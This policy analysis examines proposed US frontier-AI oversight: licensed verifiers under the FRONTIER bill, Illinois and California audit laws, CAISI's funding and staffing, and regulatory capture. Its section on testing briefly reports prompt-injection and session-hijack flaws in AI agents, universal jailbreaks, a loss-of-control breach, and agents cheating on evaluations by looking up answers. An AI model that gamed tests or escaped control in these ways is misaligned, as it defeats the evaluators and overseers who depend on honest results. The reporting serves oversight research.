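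Neither check would apply to developers in the lowest tier. The Associated Press reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers. The institute's US policy director argues that more powerful models are harder to oversee.

The scheme would start slowly. If FRONTIER became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of June. If the Under Secretary then licensed the first IVO in October, developers already in the top tier would have until October 2028 to hire one, and some of the first reports might not arrive until spring 2029. The bill sets no deadline for granting the first licence, so an Under Secretary who disliked the scheme could stop it by licensing nobody.

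### When a verifier finds a weakness

A top-tier developer that refused to hire an IVO, withheld records or missed a reporting deadline could owe up to $1 million a day. But the bill lists no penalty for leaving a serious weakness unfixed. If the developer's plans are inadequate, the IVO can say so in its opinion, which the developer must pass on to the government. Officials could then order another assessment or publicly criticise the company, but the Secretary could suspend the model only if the risk were imminent.

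The Under Secretary might be able to fill this gap by regulation. The licensing rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but that phrase may refer to corrective action by verifiers, not developers. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) identified the same problem in the June draft of the Great American AI Act and warned against relying on courts to accept a broad reading of an agency's powers. Fathom, which supports FRONTIER, also wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

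The main penalty for a careless IVO would be losing its licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless the IVO had reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer ignored. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems, but also a reason to list every conceivable weakness, which could make it harder for officials to find the serious ones.

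The bill would let victims of a catastrophe sue the IVO only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had followed the rules would be immune. Some protection is reasonable, since no small firm could insure against a billion-dollar disaster. But the immunity also removes a reason to be careful, so the scheme depends heavily on officials' willingness to revoke licences.

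The Under Secretary may be reluctant to revoke a licence if there are only a few IVOs. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four firms could audit the largest American companies. Three years later, federal prosecutors let one of them, KPMG, pay $456 million to avoid a trial over illegal tax shelters, and many observers thought the government feared being left with three. An Under Secretary with two licensed IVOs would face a harder choice, because revoking one licence could leave half the leading developers without a verifier.

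### What the June draft and the November revision do differently

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Section 112 of the June draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would have required every large developer to hire a licensed IVO twice a year to check both its compliance and the adequacy of its framework. FRONTIER later separated these two jobs. Under the draft, CAISI would have licensed the IVOs, published summaries of their findings and referred violations to the Attorney General.

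FRONTIER would subject fewer companies to the stricter examination. King defends the tiers as a way to match scrutiny to risk, but would place a company in the top tier if it met either the spending or the revenue test. A company that spends heavily but has little revenue would then also need an IVO.

The November revision adds disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. It would also let states keep stricter laws, which matters because Illinois is the first state to require audits of frontier developers.

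### Illinois and California

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. By July, Bullock was calling it a state law that had not yet taken effect. The bill requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency can see the reports, and the public gets a summary.

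California chose a voluntary scheme. By July 2026, its legislators had removed audit requirements from at least three AI bills, including SB 53. In September, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate qualified auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). The signed version omits the commission proposed in earlier drafts. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors.

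| | FRONTIER: IVO | FRONTIER: yearly audit | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must hire one | Top-tier developers | Developers in the top two tiers | Large frontier developers | Nobody |
| Main question | Is the framework adequate? | Does the developer follow its framework? | Does the developer comply with the law? | How risky is the AI system? |
| Official approval of the examiner | Licence | None | None | Designation |
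| Who in government gets the findings | Under Secretary; attorneys general | Under Secretary; attorneys general | Attorney general; emergency agency | Nobody automatically |

The enacted text of SB 813, which GovBuddy reproduces, requires each IVO to send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and changes in its funding, but not on what it found at any company. An IVO could conclude that a model was dangerous, tell only the developer, and still satisfy the reporting rules.

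A developer may still want an audit because courts can treat it as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm. But a critical audit could help the victims' case, so the law gives companies a reason to look for a lenient auditor, or to have problems found informally before the official audit begins.

Illinois has the opposite combination, a compulsory audit with little control over who performs it. Auditors must have "demonstrated competence" and follow generally accepted standards, but Bullock notes that the law doesn't explicitly let any agency write more detailed rules. He expects auditors to compete to cause developers the least trouble, restrained mainly by the uncertain threat of lawsuits.

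OpenAI called California's laws a step in the right direction but would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments. The two states' approaches would be stronger combined, with a compulsory audit by a firm that the government has approved and can disqualify. FRONTIER includes such an audit for the largest developers.

### The company chooses and pays

In all of these schemes the developer normally chooses and pays its own verifier. King thinks competition would reward good work, because no developer wants a verifier with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. That is probably true, but developers may also avoid a verifier with a reputation for being strict.

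SB 813 and FRONTIER's rules for the yearly audit both forbid payment that depends on the results. For IVOs, FRONTIER leaves whether to forbid such payment to the Under Secretary's regulations. SB 813 expressly lets an IVO charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate. A ban on conditional payment prevents an outright bribe, but a developer that receives a harsh report can still pay in full and hire someone else next time.

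FRONTIER also bars a developer and its yearly auditor from having a financial interest in each other, but doesn't define "financial interest". The term clearly covers shares but may not cover a consulting contract. An auditor might therefore earn, for example, $2 million from checking a company's framework and $10 million from helping to write it.

The small number of clients makes the problem worse. If three IVOs shared six developers equally, losing one client would cost an IVO half its verification revenue, whereas a large accounting firm can afford to lose almost any single client.

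Licensing private verifiers separates a company from its examiner more than aviation law does, since the FAA lets Boeing's own employees certify parts of its aircraft. Approving a model that later causes a disaster can also hurt a verifier more than losing a client would. In 1990 a federal appeals court reasoned similarly that a large accounting firm would be irrational to risk its reputation for one client's fees.

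### Enron and the credit ratings

Arthur Andersen took that risk with Enron, an energy company that hid debts in a network of partnerships. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. This was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the partner in charge of the account depended on it far more than the firm did. When one of Andersen's accounting specialists objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

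Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after admitting it had overstated several years of profits by almost $600 million. A jury convicted its auditor, Arthur Andersen, of obstructing justice by shredding documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost nearly all its clients and staff. Losing its reputation destroyed Andersen, as the appeals court's argument implied it would, but the fear of that loss had not been enough to make its partners resist Enron.

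Rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. A 2012 study by the economists John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's in the years when only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P also began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

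Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could ask several credit rating agencies for a preliminary view of a mortgage security and hire the one that offered the best rating. The official inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Bad models and falling house prices contributed, so the banks' payments to the agencies can't explain all of the downgrades.

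Competition doesn't seem to have made credit ratings more accurate. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became worse at predicting default. This is evidence against relying on competition among IVOs when developers choose which one verifies them.

AI verifiers might do even worse than rating agencies, because their mistakes would be harder to detect. A bond eventually defaults or pays out, and after a few thousand bonds anyone can measure an agency's accuracy. Most models will never cause a catastrophe even if their safeguards are poor, so a careless verifier could have a clean record for years.

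### What the auditing board changed

Before Enron collapsed, American accounting firms mostly supervised one another through peer review. Deloitte gave Andersen, Enron's auditor, a favourable report within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy. In 2002 Congress replaced peer review with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which writes auditing standards, inspects firms (the largest every year) and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies.

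The same law banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to its independent directors, though the company still pays the auditor.

Inspections appear to have improved audits. In a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the United States, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the board could inspect with auditors whose governments blocked inspections. Auditors subject to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in internal controls, and their clients manipulated earnings less. The countries also differed in other ways, so inspections may not explain the whole difference.

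But many audits are still poor. The board's staff expected to find that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023. The board deliberately picks risky audits, so the share across all audits is probably lower. Even so, two decades of inspections have not solved the problem, although the field has detailed standards and thousands of trained inspectors and auditors.

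FRONTIER would give the Under Secretary some similar powers over IVOs. The Under Secretary could read their full reports and, at any time, order a new assessment to check the findings of an earlier one. But the bill doesn't ban IVOs from selling consulting to developers or stop developers' managers from choosing their IVO. The Under Secretary could probably do both by regulation, and the record in accounting suggests that Congress should require both.

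### Ways to reduce the conflict

The best evidence for having the regulator assign verifiers comes from Gujarat, an Indian state where factories had to hire private firms to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there with several hundred plants. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, but 59% actually did.

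The researchers randomly chose a group of plants, assigned auditors to them at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accurate reports. Auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The researchers tested all the changes together, so they can't tell how much each one contributed.

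An AI regulator could copy Gujarat's assignment of auditors and its central fund more easily than its accuracy checks. Inspectors in Gujarat could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney again, but if two IVOs disagree about whether a model could help build a weapon, nobody has a correct answer to compare them with. The regulator could still check simpler matters, such as whether an IVO ran all the tests it reported and whether another team gets the same results.

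Assigning verifiers to AI companies would resemble a plan the Senate voted for in 2010, under which a board would have assigned rating agencies to certain complex securities. The final law only required a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) never adopted the plan. Critics argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well. With AI, an official could also assign the harshest verifier to a company the president disliked. A random draw among qualified verifiers would prevent this, though it would achieve little if only two were qualified.

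**Pooled funding.** Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 suggests government funding or a common fund, so that evaluators don't depend financially on any one developer. The framework would also let evaluators publish most of their concerns. A common fund does little by itself, because if developers still choose their verifiers, a verifier that wants work has to please them. It works best when verifiers are assigned to developers.

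The law could require a company to change its verifier every few years. The outgoing firm would know that its successor might find whatever it had missed, and it would have no long contract to protect. The European Union generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, while American law requires only a change of lead partner, after five. Rotation would be riskier in AI because a new verifier would need months to understand a developer's systems, and the company could train its most dangerous model during that time. A sensible compromise might be to change the lead assessor more often than the verification firm.

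FRONTIER would have the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. *Congress moves at tech pace* praises this as a lesson from finance. But the GAO can only make recommendations. Its first report would also be due within a year of enactment, when there might be no IVOs to study. Later reports would be more useful if Congress also asked for comparisons, such as whether strict IVOs lose more clients than lenient ones.

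Assignment addresses the conflict most directly, and Congress could adopt it without giving up private verifiers. It would reduce the competition that King values, but verifiers could still compete for licences and for a larger share of the assignments. Officials, rather than developers, would judge their work.

### A self-regulatory body

In July 2026, the White House was reportedly considering a different kind of private regulator, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Most American brokerage firms have to belong to FINRA and pay its fees. It writes rules for them, inspects them and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission must approve its rules and can overturn its punishments.

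A single body would prevent developers from shopping for a lenient verifier. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no one firm can easily dominate it. But an AI version might have only six members, each supplying about a sixth of its money, and any two or three could threaten its budget by refusing to cooperate. The members would also share an interest in weak rules, and the body would give them an official place to discuss that interest.

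The Constitution limits how much power a private verifier can have. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal companies help set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a revised coal law under which industry boards proposed minimum prices and a federal commission made the final decision. Lower courts have since generally allowed private bodies to help regulate an industry if a government agency supervises them and can overrule them.

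FINRA has come close to that limit. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington temporarily barred it from expelling a brokerage firm, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had reviewed the decision. Expulsion would have put Alpine out of business before any government official had considered the case. By the same reasoning, a private AI body would probably need government review before it could withdraw a developer's right to operate.

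FRONTIER's IVOs are less open to constitutional objection because their role is only advisory and the Secretary makes the decisions. If Congress made their recommendations binding to close the enforcement gap, it should let developers appeal to the Under Secretary before complying. That would answer much of the objection, but the Under Secretary would need staff who could judge whether the IVO was right.

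### The auditors due by 31 December

The administration has meanwhile relied on the voluntary accord that six companies signed in September. In the one-page document, the companies promise internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and board reviews, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). When the White House launched its AI task force, it had not given the task force any role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.

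On 3 December the task force met representatives of the companies and set dates. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to have its own safety team and an outside auditor checking its models by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Amazon and Microsoft, which also build large models, were not among the companies named.

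The accord is faster than any of the bills and would bring outsiders into several leading laboratories long before FRONTIER could. But the commitments CNA lists don't set qualifications for the auditors or require them to send their findings to the government. Scott Kupor, the task force's vice chair, suggested in October that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify and enforce compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The accord gives officials no legal right to do either.

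Jay Clayton, who leads the task force and once chaired the SEC, has pointed to finance as a model, where regulators and the industry worked out together how to measure risk. But that history includes a clear failure. From 2004 the SEC supervised the five largest independent investment banks under a voluntary programme that let them use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed. By September 2008 one had gone bankrupt and two had sold themselves to avoid bankruptcy. The SEC's chairman closed the programme that month and concluded that voluntary regulation does not work.

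The companies will also choose their auditors before any federal rules on independence exist. If Congress later passes a law on IVOs, those auditors will have experience that no new firm can match, and developers will probably ask to keep them. The Under Secretary could require the auditors to apply for licences like everyone else, but it would be difficult to reject the only firms that have worked inside the laboratories.

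## Staff, money and technical skill

An official who can suspend a model or revoke a verifier's licence needs staff who can judge the evidence. In June 2026, CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model only days before the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw it. But its results apparently had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which describes a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI has skilled staff, but it is small and no company has to listen to it. The three leading bills would give CAISI, or a new office beside it, far more work. (Its official name since the autumn is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but the bills from earlier in the year use the old abbreviation.)

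### CAISI and its counterparts

Britain's AI Security Institute is the closest equivalent to CAISI. It is a government testing centre that also has no regulatory powers, whereas the EU's AI Office is a regulator. The British and European figures in this table come from the bodies themselves and date from 2025.

| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, plus about $5 million from a loan | About £66 million a year | Part of the EU budget, including about €9 million for outside help with safety testing |
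| Staff | No official count for the centre alone | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125, including lawyers and policy staff |
| Pay for technical posts | $143,913 or $169,279 in the latest budget request | £65,000 to £145,000 | EU pay scales |

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. Transformer includes the loan in its count and finds that the British institute has almost six times as much money as CAISI and more than three times as many staff.

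CAISI's size is hard to determine because NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives only a total of 93 posts for all of NIST's AI work. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computers or contractors.

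The EU's AI Office looks larger, but many of its staff promote AI adoption, fund research or work on rules for other kinds of AI. It has turned to contractors for part of its testing, including tests for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks.

**Computing.** The British institute has priority access to a national computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. IFP's budget for a fully equipped CAISI implies about $6 million a year for computing. That may be enough for ordinary tests, which evaluators can run on a developer's own servers, but the developer may then be able to see the test questions. Evaluators also need their own machines if they want to retrain a model or study its internal workings.

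Developers spend far more than oversight bodies do. FRONTIER's top tier starts at $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, or about $9 million a day. A developer at that threshold would spend CAISI's yearly appropriation in about 26 hours. An oversight body doesn't need to match this spending, because testing a model costs far less than training one, but it does have to compete with developers for the same staff.

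### Authorised money and appropriated money

Congress normally funds a programme in two steps. An authorisation creates the programme and often states how much it may receive. An appropriation then provides money the agency can spend. Congress often appropriates less than it has authorised, and sometimes appropriates nothing.

*January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the fiscal 2026 appropriations package set aside at least $55 million for NIST's existing AI measurement work and up to $10 million for CAISI. The "up to" wording, which Federal Budget IQ quotes from the statement that accompanied the package, meant NIST could give CAISI less. CAISI had received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its budget therefore did not grow while the models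 it tests became much more capable.

The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorised ten times as much, $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Even if Congress had passed it, CAISI would have received the money only after a separate appropriations law. The money would also have had to cover many tasks besides frontier testing, since the U.S. House of Representatives draft lists at least 17 duties for the centre's director, including work on labelling synthetic content and national AI standards for agriculture.

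Obernolte's separate bill to put CAISI into law would authorise only $20 million a year. He told a July hearing that the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million, and he had offered an amendment for that amount in committee before withdrawing it. FedScoop reports that he explained nobody could yet know the exact amount. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that kept the bill from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

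| Amount a year | What it represents |
|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 |
| $20 million | Authorisation in Obernolte's bill, which the House has not passed |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a limited CAISI |
| $27 million | The administration's request for fiscal 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for a fully equipped CAISI |
| $100 million | Authorisation in the June draft |

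IFP's limited version of CAISI could run basic tests for the most serious risks and write baseline standards, but it would have little capacity to work with industry or foreign partners. The $84 million version could carry out all the centre's tasks under President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Neither estimate covers licensing verifiers, writing binding rules or defending them in court. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's institute as a share of total government spending.

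Under the administration's request, a larger budget might add little testing in its first year. The request would add 34 posts, but NIST counts them as 25 full-time employees for 2027 because hiring takes time. The number of published test reports would rise from four to eight that year, and to 12 by 2029. Those reports are meant to cover all frontier models, including Chinese ones. NIST wrote the request before the newest models appeared.

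### Pay, hiring and clearances

Most of the scientists in NIST's request would earn $143,913 or $169,279. Frontier laboratories advertise salaries above $300,000 for comparable research posts, not counting shares. In an extreme case, the New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta had offered one young researcher about $250 million over four years. One year of that pay would be about six times CAISI's appropriation.

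Government can narrow this gap but not close it. IFP assumes an average salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington at the time, and thinks senior researchers would need more, which special pay rules for senior scientists allow. The House Science Committee's version of Obernolte's bill, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would go further by letting the Commerce Secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal rules and pay them as much as the vice president's official salary, about $290,000. They could lead a strong testing team, but the bill would leave everyone below them on ordinary pay.

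Hiring speed matters almost as much as pay, since a good engineer may have another offer within a week. Federal managers normally have to advertise a post, rank the applicants and choose from a shortlist. Direct-hire authority lets them skip the ranking, and the government's personnel office has allowed it for several kinds of AI job since late 2023.

Waiting for security clearances can delay the work. Evaluators need a clearance to test models against classified information about weapons or foreign hackers, and a top-secret clearance often takes more than six months. Clearances also go almost entirely to citizens, which excludes many of the field's best researchers. An oversight body could start uncleared staff on unclassified tests, but those staff could not see some of the evidence behind a decision to suspend a model.

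Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the July hearing that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", since the private sector can easily pay them more. Someone on a temporary posting would give up a high salary for two years instead of a whole career. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also offers guest researcher arrangements. But the main federal programme for borrowing outside staff accepts people from universities, nonprofits and state governments, not for-profit companies, so an engineer from OpenAI would normally have to resign before joining.

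Staff seconded from developers would bring the most current knowledge, but they might soon be testing their former colleagues' work or seeing a competitor's secrets. They could work on general methods, such as measuring how much a model helps with a cyberattack, without access to rivals' models. Britain's institute has hired many people outright from developers. Its top pay of £145,000 is low by industry standards, so interesting work and access to unreleased models probably attract some of them.

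### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director of CAISI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials acted after realising he had worked at Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term. Fall left in July, and Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that Arvind Raman took over as acting head. Raman also directs NIST, which has about 2,500 employees.

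In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By November CAISI had also lost other staff. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, two former officials said the White House had asked CAISI officials to report to it informally.

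Some people think this could bring CAISI more attention and money, and its staff did have little say in June. Critics worry that officials will soften findings to please the industry. Losing experienced staff is a more immediate problem. If CAISI has a few dozen people, it could lose most of what it knows about a particular risk or developer when three senior ones leave.

Obernolte's bill would address part of this. The Commerce Secretary would have three months to appoint a director, and the White House would have to include that director in its discussions of AI policy. The director could also send assessments straight to the National Security Council. But the bill doesn't protect the director from dismissal, and its provisions on the centre would expire after five years. A researcher deciding whether to leave a laboratory might reasonably see both as risks.

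### What the testing has found and missed

CAISI announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions of their models with safeguards weakened or removed.

In 2025 its testers found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This is good evidence that a small team with the right access can improve a product, at least when the developer wants its help.

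CAISI has also published tests of Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the Office of Senator Ted Budd, credits such work with steering businesses away from unsafe products. NIST says CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro in April 2026.

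Britain's institute has a stronger public record on American models than CAISI. In a December 2025 report covering more than 30 systems, it reported finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets around safeguards, in every system it tested. But jailbreaking was getting harder. Its experts needed about ten minutes to break one model's protection against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may still have found some and reported them privately or in classified form.

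Both institutes have concentrated on what a person could do with a model. CAISI's official task list, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks to focus on in unclassified tests. It doesn't include loss of control, the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face breach. An evaluation shortly before release would also have come too late for that breach, which began during an internal test. Models can also distort the results by cheating, which CAISI has documented in its own tests, where agents did things like look up the answers online.

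In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing model assessments, so outsiders can no longer judge its recent work properly. Only months earlier, NIST had asked Congress for $5 million to research frontier models and publish evaluations of them. NIST's website does list an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people do harmful things. But the public has little information about the American models that most of the bills are about.

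Obernolte's bill would allow, but not require, CAISI's director to publish evaluations. It would also bar any government from using information that a developer voluntarily gave the centre to regulate that developer's related activities. This might make companies more willing to cooperate, but if CAISI discovered a serious danger with a developer's help, the Commerce Secretary might need separate evidence before acting on it.

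### Where the money could come from

CAISI depends on yearly appropriations, the least predictable source of funding. Its managers can't safely promise a researcher a three-year project, and if Congress misses its deadline, most staff may have to stop work until it passes a funding law. The federal shutdown in autumn 2025 lasted 43 days, longer than the 30-day review period in the American AI Security Act. The British government usually sets departments' budgets several years ahead, and the EU's budget runs for seven years, so their bodies can plan further ahead.

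In the meantime, the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to federal government technology, lent CAISI $10 million spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, a period that ended in September 2026. IFP suggests other short-term sources, such as moving money within NIST, drawing on a Commerce Department reserve or selling evaluations to other agencies. The officials who provide such money can usually take it back.

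An oversight body could be funded by fees on developers, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all its budget from the companies it regulates. If six frontier developers shared IFP's $84 million equally, each would pay $14 million a year, less than 1% of the average yearly revenue that puts a company in FRONTIER's top tier. Fees can grow with the number of models, and taxpayers don't have to pay for oversight of a rich industry. But if one of the six closed or merged with another, the remaining five would each owe $16.8 million. Developers could also gain influence over a regulator that relies on so few of them for money. Congress usually still has to approve how such fees are spent, so the yearly negotiation continues unless the law says otherwise.

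Charter fees could fund an oversight body without a yearly appropriation. The federal office that charters national banks already funds itself this way, through regular charges on those banks. Jayapal's National AI Charter Authority is modeled on bank chartering and could be funded the same way. It would need to charge yearly, because a fee paid only when a charter came up for reapproval every ten years would leave long gaps. Congress can still cut funding that sits outside the yearly appropriations process. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's standing right to draw money from the Federal Reserve, but Congress cut the maximum almost in half the following year.

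Penalties are the worst source of funding because a body that kept them would have an incentive to fine companies, and it would run short of money in a year when everyone obeyed the law. One violation of FRONTIER's reporting rules could cost a developer $1 million a day, so a ten-day violation could match CAISI's yearly appropriation. Federal officials normally have to hand penalties to the Treasury. A sensible combination might be a yearly fee for routine testing and an appropriation for work that benefits everyone, such as research on new tests.

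### How many evaluators would a testing law need?

An oversight body can estimate how many evaluators it needs by multiplying the number of covered releases a year by the evaluator-weeks each one takes, then dividing by the number of weeks each evaluator can spend on testing in a year.

In the earlier case, five developers each release six models a year, for 30 releases in all. Testing each model takes ten people four weeks, or 40 evaluator-weeks, so the year's releases require 1,200 evaluator-weeks. After holidays, illness, training and work on new tests, each person has 40 weeks a year for evaluations, so the body needs 30 evaluators. If releases double to 60, it needs 60 evaluators.

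| Evaluators | Models they can test in a year | Untested after a year with 30 releases | Untested after a year with 60 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 45 | 45 | 0 | 15 |

A body that is already slightly short of staff suffers most when releases increase. With 20 evaluators, doubling the number of releases quadruples the number of untested models. If developers must wait for approval, the backlog grows by another 40 models in the second year.

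At IFP's estimate of $350,000 each, 30 evaluators would cost $10.5 million, slightly more than CAISI's whole appropriation. The SAFE AI Act draft would require tests before internal use as well as before release, and that change alone could nearly double the number of evaluations. Sixty evaluators would cost $21 million, slightly more than Obernolte's bill would authorise. Neither estimate includes extra computing, tests of Chinese models or the centre's other duties.

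The most uncertain number is the 40 evaluator-weeks. CAISI has done about 40 evaluations in less than two years alongside other work, which suggests that many of its tests take less time than this. Automated tests could reduce the number further, but someone still has to read what the model did. IFP points out that evaluators may need to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to learn whether it really solved a problem or failed because the test was flawed. A thorough search for loss of control could take far longer than four weeks.

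Staffing for the average workload can also leave too few evaluators for the busiest months. Thirty evaluators make three teams of ten, which is enough for the year as a whole. If five developers released models in the same month, as competitors sometimes do, two models would have to wait. Managers could split the teams and test all five less thoroughly, or keep a fourth team that had little to do for part of the year. Legislators may find it hard to defend paying for idle evaluators, although fire departments also pay staff to be available between emergencies.

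## How regulatory capture happens, and the evidence in AI

Regulatory capture happens when an industry lastingly shifts its regulator away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. Companies can do this without bribery, by controlling the information the regulator receives, hiring its staff, or persuading a legislature to pass a weak law for it to enforce. The United States has no federal AI regulator to capture yet, so most of the evidence in AI concerns legislators.

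### Why industries get the rules they want

The best-known theory of regulatory capture comes from the economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that industries usually seek out regulation, and that governments design and run it mainly for those industries' benefit.

Stigler began with the government's power to force people to do things, which no company has. A politically powerful industry could ask the government for money, but new companies would then enter the business to share it, so the industry prefers rules that keep them out. The federal board that regulated airlines, for example, had not let any new major airline start since Congress created it in 1938. Industries also use rules against competitors in other industries. In the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from railroads, Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds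 of cargo if it served two or more railroad stations. A truck that served only one station, and so didn't compete with the railroad, could carry 14,000.

Stigler drew on Mancur Olson's work to explain why voters put up with this, as ProMarket (2021), a website of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, points out. Olson, who summarised his theory in *collective action* (2008), started from the fact that a group's success benefits all its members, including those who did nothing to help. Someone who acts alone gets a tenth of the benefit in a group of ten equal members, but only a millionth in a group of a million. Small groups can also bargain over who contributes, while large ones usually need to reward members or punish free riders, as when a union makes membership a condition of employment.

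### A rule that costs five companies $2 billion

Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI developers $400 million each and benefit 100 million people by $30 each. The public would gain $3 billion and the developers would lose $2 billion, so the rule is worth having. But each developer has far more at stake than any one citizen.

A developer would profit from a $10 million lobbying campaign if it cut the rule's chance of passing by more than 2.5 percentage points, since 2.5% of the $400 million at stake is $10 million. A citizen who gave $10 to the other side would come out ahead only if the gift raised that chance by more than 33 percentage points. No $10 donation can do that, so a citizen who thinks only about money won't give. If everyone gave $1, the public would have $100 million to spend, but each person does better by letting the others pay.

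Each developer is also tempted to let the others pay, because a company that defeated the rule alone would pay the whole cost and get a fifth of the savings. But that fifth is worth $400 million, and five companies can easily agree to share the cost. If each developer spent $10 million and one citizen in 1,000 gave $10, the developers would spend $50 million and the public $1 million.

The example leaves out some factors that help the public. Politicians want votes, advocacy groups can find a few rich donors, and many people care about more than their own $30. In 1978 Congress voted to end the airline board's control over new airlines, although most of the big airlines opposed this. Companies may also want different things from one another, as the leading AI developers do.

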